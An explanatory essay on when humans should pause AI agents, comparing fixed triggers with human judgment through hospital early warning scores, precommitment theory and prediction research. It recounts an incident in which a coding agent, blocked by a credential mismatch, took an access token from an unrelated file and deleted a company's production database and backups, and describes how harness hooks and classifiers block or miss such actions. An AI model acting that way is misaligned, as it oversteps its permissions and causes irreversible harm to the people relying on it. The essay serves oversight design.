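# Fixed escalation triggers versus judgment in the moment: when should a human pause an AI agent?

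## What is being compared when a trigger is set against a judgment?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Agents can now work for hours without help, and the people who run them need a way to stop one before it does damage. They can agree on a criterion beforehand and stop the agent whenever it is met, or they can let whoever is watching decide at the time that something is wrong. Hospitals have faced the same choice for decades. A ward nurse may call the intensive-care team because a patient's score has reached a set number, or because the patient looks ill, and researchers have spent years measuring how well each works. Most comparable experiments on AI agents date from 2026.

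People use "trigger" and "judgment" for several quite different arrangements, though, so it helps to begin with what a pause interrupts.

### The loop and the gap in it

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends the result to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

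The model can act on files and databases only by writing text that requests a command, and another program, the harness, runs the command. Most of the pauses discussed here happen between the request and the execution, which the harness can delay for as long as its operators want.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach small programs called hooks that run just before a tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* lists four answers a hook can return. "Allow" skips the usual request for permission. "Ask" prompts the user to approve or reject the call. "Deny" cancels the call and gives the model the reason. "Defer" ends the turn but preserves the call, so someone can answer later and resume.

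*Blocking* an agent means denying one action while the loop continues, and the model will often try another route. *Pausing* it means stopping the loop until something restarts it. *Escalating* means passing the decision to a human, or to a more expert team, before going on. A block that no human hears about leaves the agent running. In Claude Code's automatic mode, repeated blocks normally bring a person back in, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a run that has no way to ask anyone continues without the blocked action.

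In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) identify three common points at which an agent stops for a human: before every consequential action, after the action but before the work continues, or only when a specific risk signal appears. They call the last kind escalation triggers, and give sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as examples of signals. Harnesses also limit the number of steps, the cost and the running time, and stop an agent that reaches a limit, whatever it is doing.

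### What a trigger consists of

A trigger is a criterion, fixed in advance, that requires a pause or a call once it is met. A complete trigger specifies the signal observed, the threshold, the required response, the deadline for that response, and who may override it. Rule-writers tend to fill in the first three and forget the last two. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules, in which each rule names an event, a condition to check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is that the user must inspect the transfer first. The syntax has no field for a deadline or for who else may approve the transfer.

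In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one web request, which removed the database that customers depended on and its backups. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab later reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database.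 Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the data.

Suppose PocketOS had wanted a trigger that stops a coding agent before it deletes production data.

The obvious signal is the text of the command. The *Hooks guide* contains a script that denies any command containing "rm -rf", the usual instruction for deleting a folder and everything inside it. A script like that would have let the PocketOS deletion through, because the agent's request to Railway contained "volumeDelete" and no "rm". A check at Railway's end would register every deletion, whichever tool sent the request.

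The **threshold** has to separate this deletion from the harmless ones that agents carry out all day. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. (A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence about what produced the action, but the mistake is easy to make.) A threshold of "production volumes only" would have failed if it relied on the agent's label for the volume. It has to rely on the host's records, or else cover every volume and accept more interruptions. Where the signal comes in degrees, the threshold is a number, such as a sum of money or the early warning score that a hospital computes from a patient's vital signs.

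The required response could be a plain block or a pause with a question to a human. The pause seems safer here because the credential mismatch was itself an obstacle, and to get around it, the agent looked for a token in a file unrelated to the task.

A rule must set the **time allowed** for a human to respond. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, and nobody can read a command, understand it and reach the keyboard that fast, so an alert to someone's phone is useless unless the command waits for the reply. The rule must also specify what happens if no reply comes. Claude Code denies an action when the server that should review it returns no verdict. Railway's dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface carried out deletions immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48 hours to both, so a deletion request still goes ahead but a human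 has two days to notice and undo it.

For the **override**, Crane wants confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and he suggests typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. Typing the name fails his own test, since an agent that can send a delete request can also type a name, and email fails it if the agent has access to the mailbox. Claude Code's documentation is more careful. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", only a later message from the user lifts the restriction, and the model's own conclusion that the review has happened does not count.

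Crane reports that the PocketOS agent's standing instructions did forbid destructive commands unless the user had asked for them. This rule described a signal and a threshold, but no other program blocked the command, and only the model that issued it was applying the rule.

### Fixed or discretionary, human or machine

Whether the criterion for pausing an agent is fixed is separate from whether a human or a machine applies it. Humans and machines both apply fixed rules, and both use judgment, but arguments about pausing agents often treat rules as belonging to machines and judgment to people. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, gives an example of human judgment in which a user notices the agent citing references that do not exist and takes over the work.

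| | A human applies it | A machine applies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed criterion** | A nurse adds up a patient's score and must call a doctor at a set value | A script denies every command that contains "rm -rf" |
| **Discretion** | A user sees an agent citing papers that do not exist and takes over | A second model reviews proposed commands and blocks those it classes as dangerous |

People misclassify the bottom right cell. For example, in Claude Code's automatic mode, a separate model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews the agent's proposed actions before they run. Most file reads and ordinary edits in the working folder skip this review. It looks like a rule because it happens every time an action is subject to it, but the classifier still uses judgment to assess each action.

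A few entries on the list of things the classifier blocks by default are about as precise as a script, such as the command "terraform destroy", which tears down a company's cloud infrastructure. Others need interpretation each time, like the one against redirecting traffic to an outside host that "doesn't fit the task". Interpretation helps when the same harm can be done with different commands. One entry covers the deletion of any data store that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name, and that description fits the PocketOS deletion however the agent phrased the command. But interpretation also makes the result less certain. The classifier takes the conversation into account, so it may allow a command in one session and block the same command in another. It also re-reads the user's stated restrictions from the transcript at each check, and a restriction can disappear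 when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which holds in every mode.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. That experiment compared machine judgment with human judgment, the two cells of the bottom row, so it doesn't show that fixed triggers beat discretion.

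Working systems also combine fixed triggers with machine and human judgment. When the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, automatic mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This fixed trigger counts machine judgments and then hands the decision to a person. Even a plain permission prompt, in which an agent asks a person to approve one action before it runs, combines the two, because a rule determines when the prompt appears and a person decides what happens next. If such a prompt fails to prevent harm, the rule may have missed the dangerous action or the person may have approved it, and these faults need different repairs.

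### Discretion upward and downward

Few real protocols rely entirely on rules or entirely on judgment. Most set a fixed trigger but allow some discretion. *Upward discretion* is the freedom to escalate when no trigger has fired, and *downward discretion* is the freedom not to escalate when one has.

Nurses use both upward and downward discretion. Archer, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, reviewed 24 studies in which experienced nurses described patients who seemed wrong to them while every vital sign was still in the normal range. A call at that point is upward discretion. O’Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021), in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, found downward discretion in a review of 18 interview and observation studies. Some staff trusted their own reading of the patient over the score. Others had patients with chronic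 lung disease, whose ordinary readings lie outside the normal range, so the score kept triggering and staff either put up with the extra calls or ignored the score.

A hospital can allow upward discretion but not downward discretion by telling nurses that they must call at a set score and may also call whenever they are worried. One argument for this rule is that misusing upward discretion leads to an unnecessary call, whereas misusing downward discretion leaves a real emergency unattended. But the example of the lung patients suggests that nurses still use downward discretion when it is banned. If the threshold is wrong for a patient, staff work around it without anyone having decided who may do so or on what grounds.

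Claude Code also makes limits easier to tighten than to loosen. A user can tighten them with a short sentence such as "don't push", and the classifier will then block pushes that the default rules permit. To loosen them, the user has to name the action and the particular thing that makes it dangerous, and some blocks remain even if the user approves the action in the conversation.

### Why hospital wards

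Several other trades watch for rare disasters, but hospital wards share several difficulties with agent supervision. Staff keep watch for long periods when usually nothing is wrong. Because harm is rare on any given shift, many alarms are false, and people who answer false alarms all day stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem among programmers as "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking "approve" without looking closely.

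Staff may also be reluctant to call. The 599 participants in O'Neill and colleagues' studies, in seven countries, described fear of a reprimand from the team they had called, fear of looking stupid, and senior doctors who resented anyone going over their heads. One nurse recalled wondering, "Is this real or am I just panicking?" Interviews like these are better for explaining hesitation than for measuring it. Still, Archer and colleagues' review, which covers research up to October 2025, finds the same fear delaying junior nurses long after scores and calling criteria had become routine. In several of the earlier studies, staff valued the score because it justified escalating. A nurse could cite a number to a doctor who had never met her and had no reason to trust her instinct. So a trigger can be useful even when the nurse has already noticed everything it detects.

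It is less clear whether anything similar holds for agents. A user may well hesitate to interrupt a run that seems to be going well, and Claude Code's automatic mode encourages the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, but neither is the same as a junior nurse's fear of a consultant.

A patient keeps deteriorating while the nurse waits for a doctor, whereas an agent held between request and execution does nothing further. This makes pausing an agent less harmful, although a pause halfway through a database migration could cause problems of its own. But a nurse usually has time to take a second set of readings, while the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

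## Why decide in advance rather than at the time?

The speed of the PocketOS deletion is one reason to decide in advance. Economists, philosophers and legal scholars have proposed other reasons, and several apply even when the person deciding has plenty of time.

### Which self to trust

*Precommitment* means deliberately restricting one's own later choices. The usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) writes that he often discusses with his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

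*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) illustrates the same problem with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab begs them not to. He speaks clearly and knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but nobody watching thinks the sailors should have let him go.

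The economist Schelling is concerned with people who want to frustrate their own later preferences, like a traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late movie. Ordinary changes of mood don't raise this problem. Someone who books a ski holiday in summer, for example, wants their winter preferences to govern the choice.

He then gives reasons for siding with the earlier self. The later self may be drowsy, overexcited, angry, panicked, or what he calls captivated. His examples of captivation include being absorbed in frustration while struggling to fix a piece of equipment. Drowsiness and captivation seem most likely to affect someone supervising an AI agent. An engineer who has spent six hours watching an agent come close to fixing a bug is probably not the best judge of whether to grant it another permission.

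But Schelling also admits to a bias. He writes only when he is awake, so his argument leaves out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed. People who write triggers have a similar bias, because they write them in a meeting, where they don't have to deal with the effects of an unnecessary pause. The earlier self deserves trust when there is a specific reason to think the later one will judge badly, not just because it decided first.

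In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of a book published in 2000, the philosopher Jon Elster lists ways of binding oneself: removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, making it available only after a delay, and keeping oneself from knowing that it exists. By Elster's definition, as given in Verbeek (2007), a person commits herself if she acts now to remove at least one of her later options without adding any new ones. Elster also assumes that people always choose what they prefer at the moment of choice. If so, merely resolving to resist the Sirens is useless, and Ulysses has to be tied to the mast.

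By this definition, a deny rule in the harness is a commitment, but the PocketOS agent's standing instruction to avoid destructive commands was not, because it left every command available. A written policy that tells a human reviewer when to stop an agent falls between the two, because the reviewer can still ignore it but may have to explain why. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is almost exactly one of Elster's devices.

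In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (1984), Schelling lists devices such as handing the car keys to somebody else and arranging delays in the hope that the crisis will pass. He recommends rules with bright lines and clear definitions, and says to "permit no exceptions." He worries that people will be tempted by the thought that a single cigarette can't do any harm. Someone supervising an AI agent may think the same way about granting one more permission.

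### Plans that fail even when nobody is tired

These arguments all assume that the later decision-maker is in some way worse than the earlier one. If both are equally calm and well informed, discretion seems at least as good as a rule, because a person free to choose can always do what the rule would have required. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, this objection weakened the general argument for monetary rules until 1977.

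That year, Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that it was wrong. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but would rather pay for dams and levees than let existing houses flood. If people believed it would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. The government makes the best available decision at every step but still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

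In the two-period version, the government chooses policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the public makes decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$. Social welfare $S$ depends on all four. The public looks ahead, so $x_1$ depends on the policy it expects later: $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Its second decision is $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. A government that waits until the second period treats $x_1$ as finished business and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

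$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0$$

A government that can bind itself at the start has one more term to consider:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0$$

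The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand, such as how many houses they build in the example. If that effect is zero, nothing is lost by waiting to decide. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their government takes the whole future into account. It does worse by waiting because people anticipate its decisions and act on them first.

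On a hospital ward, this argument can apply only to the staff, because a patient's heart rate doesn't depend on how lenient the nurse is likely to be. It fits AI agents better, because the people who give them work anticipate how reviewers will act. If engineers know that a reviewer will always let a half-finished database migration run to the end, since stopping halfway is worse, they have less reason to split the job into stages or copy the database first. A fixed rule that stops any migration without a copy would change what they do before the run starts.

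Such a rule can be flexible. Kydland and Prescott allow policies that respond to whatever the policymaker observes, provided the response is decided beforehand.

### What a rule leaves out

Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, while "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard, and a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by whether the law gets its content before or after people act.

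His analysis is mostly about how much effort rules and standards take. Whoever writes a rule works out the right content once, whereas under a standard people have to work it out again for each case. Rules are therefore worth writing for situations that recur often. Coding agents delete files all day, so it is worth someone's time to work out in advance which deletions need a human. A rule is probably not worth writing for a negotiation with one supplier that an agent will conduct once.

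Critics often object that a rule covers both too much and too little. The "rm -rf" script, for example, misses the PocketOS deletion but interrupts an agent that is only clearing out a temporary folder. Kaplow's distinction weakens this objection, much of which applies only to simple rules. How detailed an instruction is and when its content is decided are separate matters, so a rule can include as many conditions as its writers like. The script's writers could exempt temporary folders and add the hosting provider's deletion requests.

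Even a detailed rule cannot account for things nobody knew when it was written. A new tool may delete data in a way nobody foresaw, or a user may mention halfway through a run that the "test" database now holds real customer records. A person deciding at the time can use that information, but may not use it well. Psychologists have studied how well people use such information for seventy years.

### Formulas against experts

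In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms a view, while in the mechanical method a formula combines the facts. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas did better in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

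Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with a meta-analysis of studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that 63 of the 136 studies favoured mechanical prediction, 65 showed no difference, and 8 favoured the clinicians. Mechanical prediction often only matched the clinicians, but that is good enough because it is much cheaper to use.

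Much of the advantage of deciding in advance seems to come from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments, then tested both on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Such a model contains no information that the clinician lacks, but it gives the same answer to the same case every time. If this carries over to AI agents, a trigger built from what a good supervisor looks for might outperform that supervisor.

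Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, points out that attempts to bring such formulas into clinical practice have generally failed. He blames this partly on the studies, which tested single, discrete decisions in a laboratory. The objection has some weight here, because someone supervising an agent chooses what to look at, asks questions and looks again, which is unlike sorting test profiles. It applies less to permission prompts, which do call for a single, discrete decision.

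Meehl himself allowed one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. It makes sense to override the formula because the injury is beyond dispute and will almost certainly keep him from going.

The broken-leg example is a weak justification for overriding formulas in general. The clinicians in Meehl's studies had information that the formulas lacked, and they were free to look for broken legs in it. Their predictions were still less accurate, so they must have missed real broken legs or seen too many that weren't there. But these studies measure average accuracy over many cases, and a broken leg is rare by definition. A method could be more accurate on average and still fail on the one case that destroys a company's data. The evidence for formulas is therefore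 much stronger for recurring kinds of trouble than for a disaster nobody has seen before.

### Does a supervisor have what intuition needs?

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had spent his studying experts with good intuition. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. This requires surroundings regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

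Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both requirements. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and found cues that were missing from the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers turned the cues into a training programme, so judgment can also be a source of rules.

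Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. When they fell ill, his confidence in his intuitions presumably grew. Kahneman and Klein use Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments like this, where feedback reinforces the wrong conclusion. A mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one, so confidence is a bad guide to whether an intuition is right.

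Someone overseeing an AI agent partly meets the first requirement. Some cues are stable. An agent that starts deleting backups, for example, is alarming whichever model it runs on. But developers replace their models every few months, and habits learned from watching one may not transfer to the next.

The bigger problem is that supervisors get little feedback. A supervisor who approves an action usually sees nothing go wrong, whether the approval was wise or lucky, and one who stops an agent seldom finds out what it would have done next. Mistaken approvals and mistaken pauses therefore go uncorrected, and a long run of approvals without visible harm could teach people that approving is safe. Drills with planted dangerous actions would provide some feedback, because whoever planted them knows the right answer.

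Expertise is also more uneven than it looks. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors who are expert with hard data such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Likewise, a programmer who is excellent at finding bugs in an agent's code may have no particular skill at noticing when the agent works around a restriction.

The formula is still not a safe default, because Kahneman and Klein set demanding conditions for formulas too. These include the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. AI agents meet the last two conditions poorly.

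However, they identify two situations in which algorithms clearly outperform people. In the first, the cues are so weak that only a consistent method can exploit them. In the second, the cues are so reliable that almost anyone would get it right, but people's attention lapses. The deletion of a production database fits the second situation well. Any engineer who read the command and knew what it would destroy would stop it, but the difficulty is having someone reading at that moment. So fixed triggers may work best for the dangers that need the least expertise to recognise.

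### A trigger and a watcher together

Most systems can use both fixed triggers and human judgment, and how the two are connected matters a great deal. Suppose a trigger catches 70% of bad episodes, meaning runs in which the agent is about to do real damage. Suppose also that a human watcher catches 85% of them when attentive but is attentive only 60% of the time. The watcher then catches 0.85 × 0.60 = 51% overall.

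Assume for now that the trigger and the watcher miss bad episodes independently of each other. If either can stop the agent on its own, a bad episode gets through only when both miss it. That happens 0.30 × 0.49 = 14.7% of the time, so together they catch 85.3%. If both must flag an episode before the agent stops, they catch only 0.70 × 0.51 = 35.7%, which is worse than either alone.

False alarms follow the same pattern. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are bad, and the trigger and an attentive watcher each raise the alarm on 5% of the 990 harmless runs.

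| Arrangement | Bad episodes stopped | Needless pauses in 990 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 70% | 50 |
| Watcher alone | 51% | 30 |
| Either may stop the agent | 85.3% | 78 |
| Trigger stops the agent unless the watcher cancels | 63.7% | 21 |
| Both must agree before the agent stops | 35.7% | 1 or 2 |
| Watcher decides when attentive, trigger decides otherwise | 79% | 50 |

If either a fixed trigger or a person's judgment can pause the agent, only about one pause in ten is for a real problem. Requiring both raises that to about seven in ten, but does not prevent most of the damage.

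The 85.3% is also probably too high, because in practice the trigger and the watcher tend to miss the same cases. The combined share is the trigger's 70% plus the watcher's 51%, minus the share that both catch. If both catch 45% instead of 35.7%, the total falls to 76%, and the watcher catches only a fifth of what the trigger misses. If the watcher catches nothing that the trigger misses, the total is 70% and the watcher adds only false alarms. This could easily happen when both rely on the same log.

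The trigger may also make the watcher worse. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence of "automation bias", in which human operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. If the watcher in the example is then attentive only 30% of the time, the trigger and watcher together catch about 78%, even if their misses are independent.

Upward discretion, shown in the third row of the table, can only add to what the trigger catches. Downward discretion reduces interruptions but loses some of what the trigger would have caught, and the size of the loss depends on what happens when nobody answers. The loss is about six percentage points in the fourth row, where the pause stands by default, and over 34 in the fifth, where the agent carries on unless the watcher confirms the alarm. Both arrangements would stop 59.5% if the watcher gave every alarm full attention, but reviewers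 who see many alarms tire of them.

In the last row, the watcher can overrule the trigger in either direction, much as nurses in a Danish hospital trial could adjust the early warning score. In the example, this arrangement stops more bad episodes than the trigger alone, with no more needless pauses. That result depends on the watcher being better than the trigger when attentive. If the two figures are swapped, so that the trigger catches 85% and an attentive watcher 70%, the arrangement stops 76%, nine points less than the trigger alone, because the watcher is free to overrule it.

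## How does a score become a trigger, and where should the threshold be set?

The catch rates and false-alarm rates in that example were assumptions. Anyone setting a real trigger chooses the two rates together, because a lower threshold catches more bad episodes but also interrupts more harmless ones. British hospitals are a useful example of this choice because the doctors who set the national threshold published the points, the required responses and most of their reasons.

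### Seven observations, one number

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors in Britain, published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 and a revised version, NEWS2, in 2017. A nurse takes six measurements, notes whether the patient needs extra oxygen, and gives each item points based on how far it is from normal. The points below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017).

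| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
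| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The nurse adds up the points, and the total determines what happens next, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017).

| Score | Minimum monitoring | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine care |
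| 1–4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 in a single sign | Hourly | The patient's medical team reviews and decides whether to escalate |
| 5 or 6 | Hourly | Urgent assessment by a clinician or team competent in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills |

This covers most of what a complete trigger needs. The deadline is the vaguest part, because the College lets each hospital define how fast "urgent" is. Sepsis guidance summarised by Primary Care Notebook is more exact, giving a clinician one hour to review a patient who scores 5 or 6. Clinicians can override the score only by escalating further than it requires.

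For example, a patient might be alert (0 points) and breathing 22 times a minute (2), with an oxygen saturation of 94% on ordinary air (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.2 (1). Her total of 7 triggers an emergency assessment, although no single sign scores 3 and a busy nurse might overlook any one of them. With a pulse of 110 she would score 6 and get an urgent review instead, and any threshold will separate some patients whose readings are this close.

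The College chose 5 and 7 based on how often each total occurs and how well it predicts death. About 5% of patients in a typical acute admissions unit score 5 or more. The College writes that a much more sensitive trigger would have overwhelmed hospitals and "justifiably fallen into disrepute", while a much less sensitive one would have fired too rarely to help.

### One bad sign or several mild ones

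Some hospitals use calling criteria instead of a total score. Staff call the rapid response team, intensive-care staff who come to the ward, when any one sign is abnormal enough. If the limits matched the three-point column of NEWS2, the patient above would not trigger a call. The College's basic objection to such criteria is that a patient can score 12, and have a very high risk of dying, without any single extreme value. It also cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions that compared NEWS with 44 sets of single-sign criteria. NEWS distinguished high-risk patients from the rest well, and the single-sign criteria produced many alarms.

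The original NEWS included a single-sign rule, which treated a score of 3 in any one sign the same as a total of 5. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues calculated the rule's effect in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, using 942,887 sets of observations from hospitals in Portsmouth. Adding the rule to a threshold of 5 would have raised escalations from 220 a day to 307. Deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive-care admissions preceded by an escalation would have risen from 2.99 a day to 3.08, which is close to a thousand extra escalations for each extra event. NEWS2 kept the rule but downgraded the response it triggers.

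The number of added alarms per extra event detected depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* reports a similar calculation for a 24-bed ward of older patients, using a modified score and four types of clinical event. On that ward, the single-sign rule added about 14 alarms for each extra event it detected.

Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, argue for going back to single signs. Their federal health centre in North Chicago lists 14 signs, any one of which brings a nurse and a doctor from intensive care within ten minutes. They examined 182 calls. Only 10 of the patients would have reached 7 points on NEWS, and 158 would have scored 4 or less. But 122 moved to a higher level of care, including 58 to intensive care.

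The way the researchers counted points weakens this result as evidence against NEWS. They gave each patient the maximum for the sign that had prompted the call and ignored the other signs. If a nurse had called about the breathing of the patient described above, this method would have given the patient 3 points and put her in the low-risk group, although her real total was 7. The study also had no comparison group and included only patients for whom somebody had called, so it can't show how many deteriorating patients the list missed.

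Still, nearly half of the signs that prompted calls have no equivalent in NEWS, and the second most common was "condition of concern", which allows nurses to use their judgment. Part of what the study attributes to single signs may be due to that judgment.

Some designs fall between single-sign triggers and total scores. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* describes a Californian hospital where staff had to call the team when a patient showed two or more of eight bedside signs. They made 88 calls per 1,000 admissions. Jarvis and colleagues suggest keeping single-sign triggers but setting the limits at more extreme values, each as dangerous on its own as a total score of 5.

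That combination might suit AI agents. A request to delete a production database is extreme enough to stop an agent by itself. The credential mismatch and the borrowed token that came before the PocketOS deletion are milder warning signs. Each probably occurs in many harmless runs, but a trigger that added points for both could have paused the agent one step earlier.

### Comparing scores fairly

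*Sensitivity* is the share of truly bad episodes that set off the alarm, and *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that turn out to be real. Lowering the threshold can make any score look sensitive, so a fair comparison of scores has to hold one kind of error constant and compare the other.

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Three were simple point scores: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score. The other three were commercial products, which they class as AI: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with a widely used hospital records system. They counted a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours as an event. They set each score's moderate threshold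 to match about the sensitivity of NEWS at 5, and its high threshold to match about the false-alarm rate of NEWS at 7.

| | Alarms that were real, moderate threshold | Median warning, moderate threshold | Alarms that were real, high threshold | Median warning, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 17.3% | 22 hours | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 9.5% | 31 hours | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| NEWS2 | 8.7% | 28 hours | 15.8% | 6 hours |
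| Modified Early Warning Score | 8.2% | 26 hours | 16.9% | 5 hours |
| Rothman Index | 6.9% | 20 hours | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 6.3% | 31 hours | 14.5% | 1 hour |

The Rothman Index's figure is zero because, at the high threshold, it missed just over half of the patients who deteriorated, and Edelson and colleagues counted each missed event as zero hours of warning. The zero does not mean that its alarms came too late.

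eCART did best. At the moderate threshold it would have caught nearly as many deteriorating patients as NEWS while setting off alarms for 41,540 fewer people. (The company that makes eCART is among the authors' affiliations.) The more surprising result is that NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, beat two of the three commercial products. A more complicated trigger is not automatically a more accurate one, and a hospital that buys one without seeing its error rates has no way to tell.

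### When the alarm changes the outcome

Once staff act on a score, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and misses another 10 who deteriorate. Then 40% of its alarms are real and its sensitivity is 80%. Now suppose doctors respond to every alarm and prevent half of those 40 deteriorations. The records will show 20 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 10 among the others, so the share of real alarms will appear to be 20% and the sensitivity 67%. If the doctors had prevented all 40, both figures would appear to be zero.

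The error can also go the other way and make a score look more accurate than it is. Many studies count a transfer to intensive care as a deterioration, but doctors decide on transfers and may order one because they saw a high score. The transfer is then counted as a correct prediction. Staff at Yale could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study. Edelson and colleagues were somewhat reassured to find the same pattern at the hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and at those that didn't.

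The study by Jarvis and colleagues had a similar problem. Staff in Portsmouth could call for help whenever they were worried, and one very abnormal sign is easier to notice and treat than several mildly abnormal ones. Some patients who scored 3 on a single sign may have avoided harm because someone acted, which would make the single-sign rule look less useful than it was.

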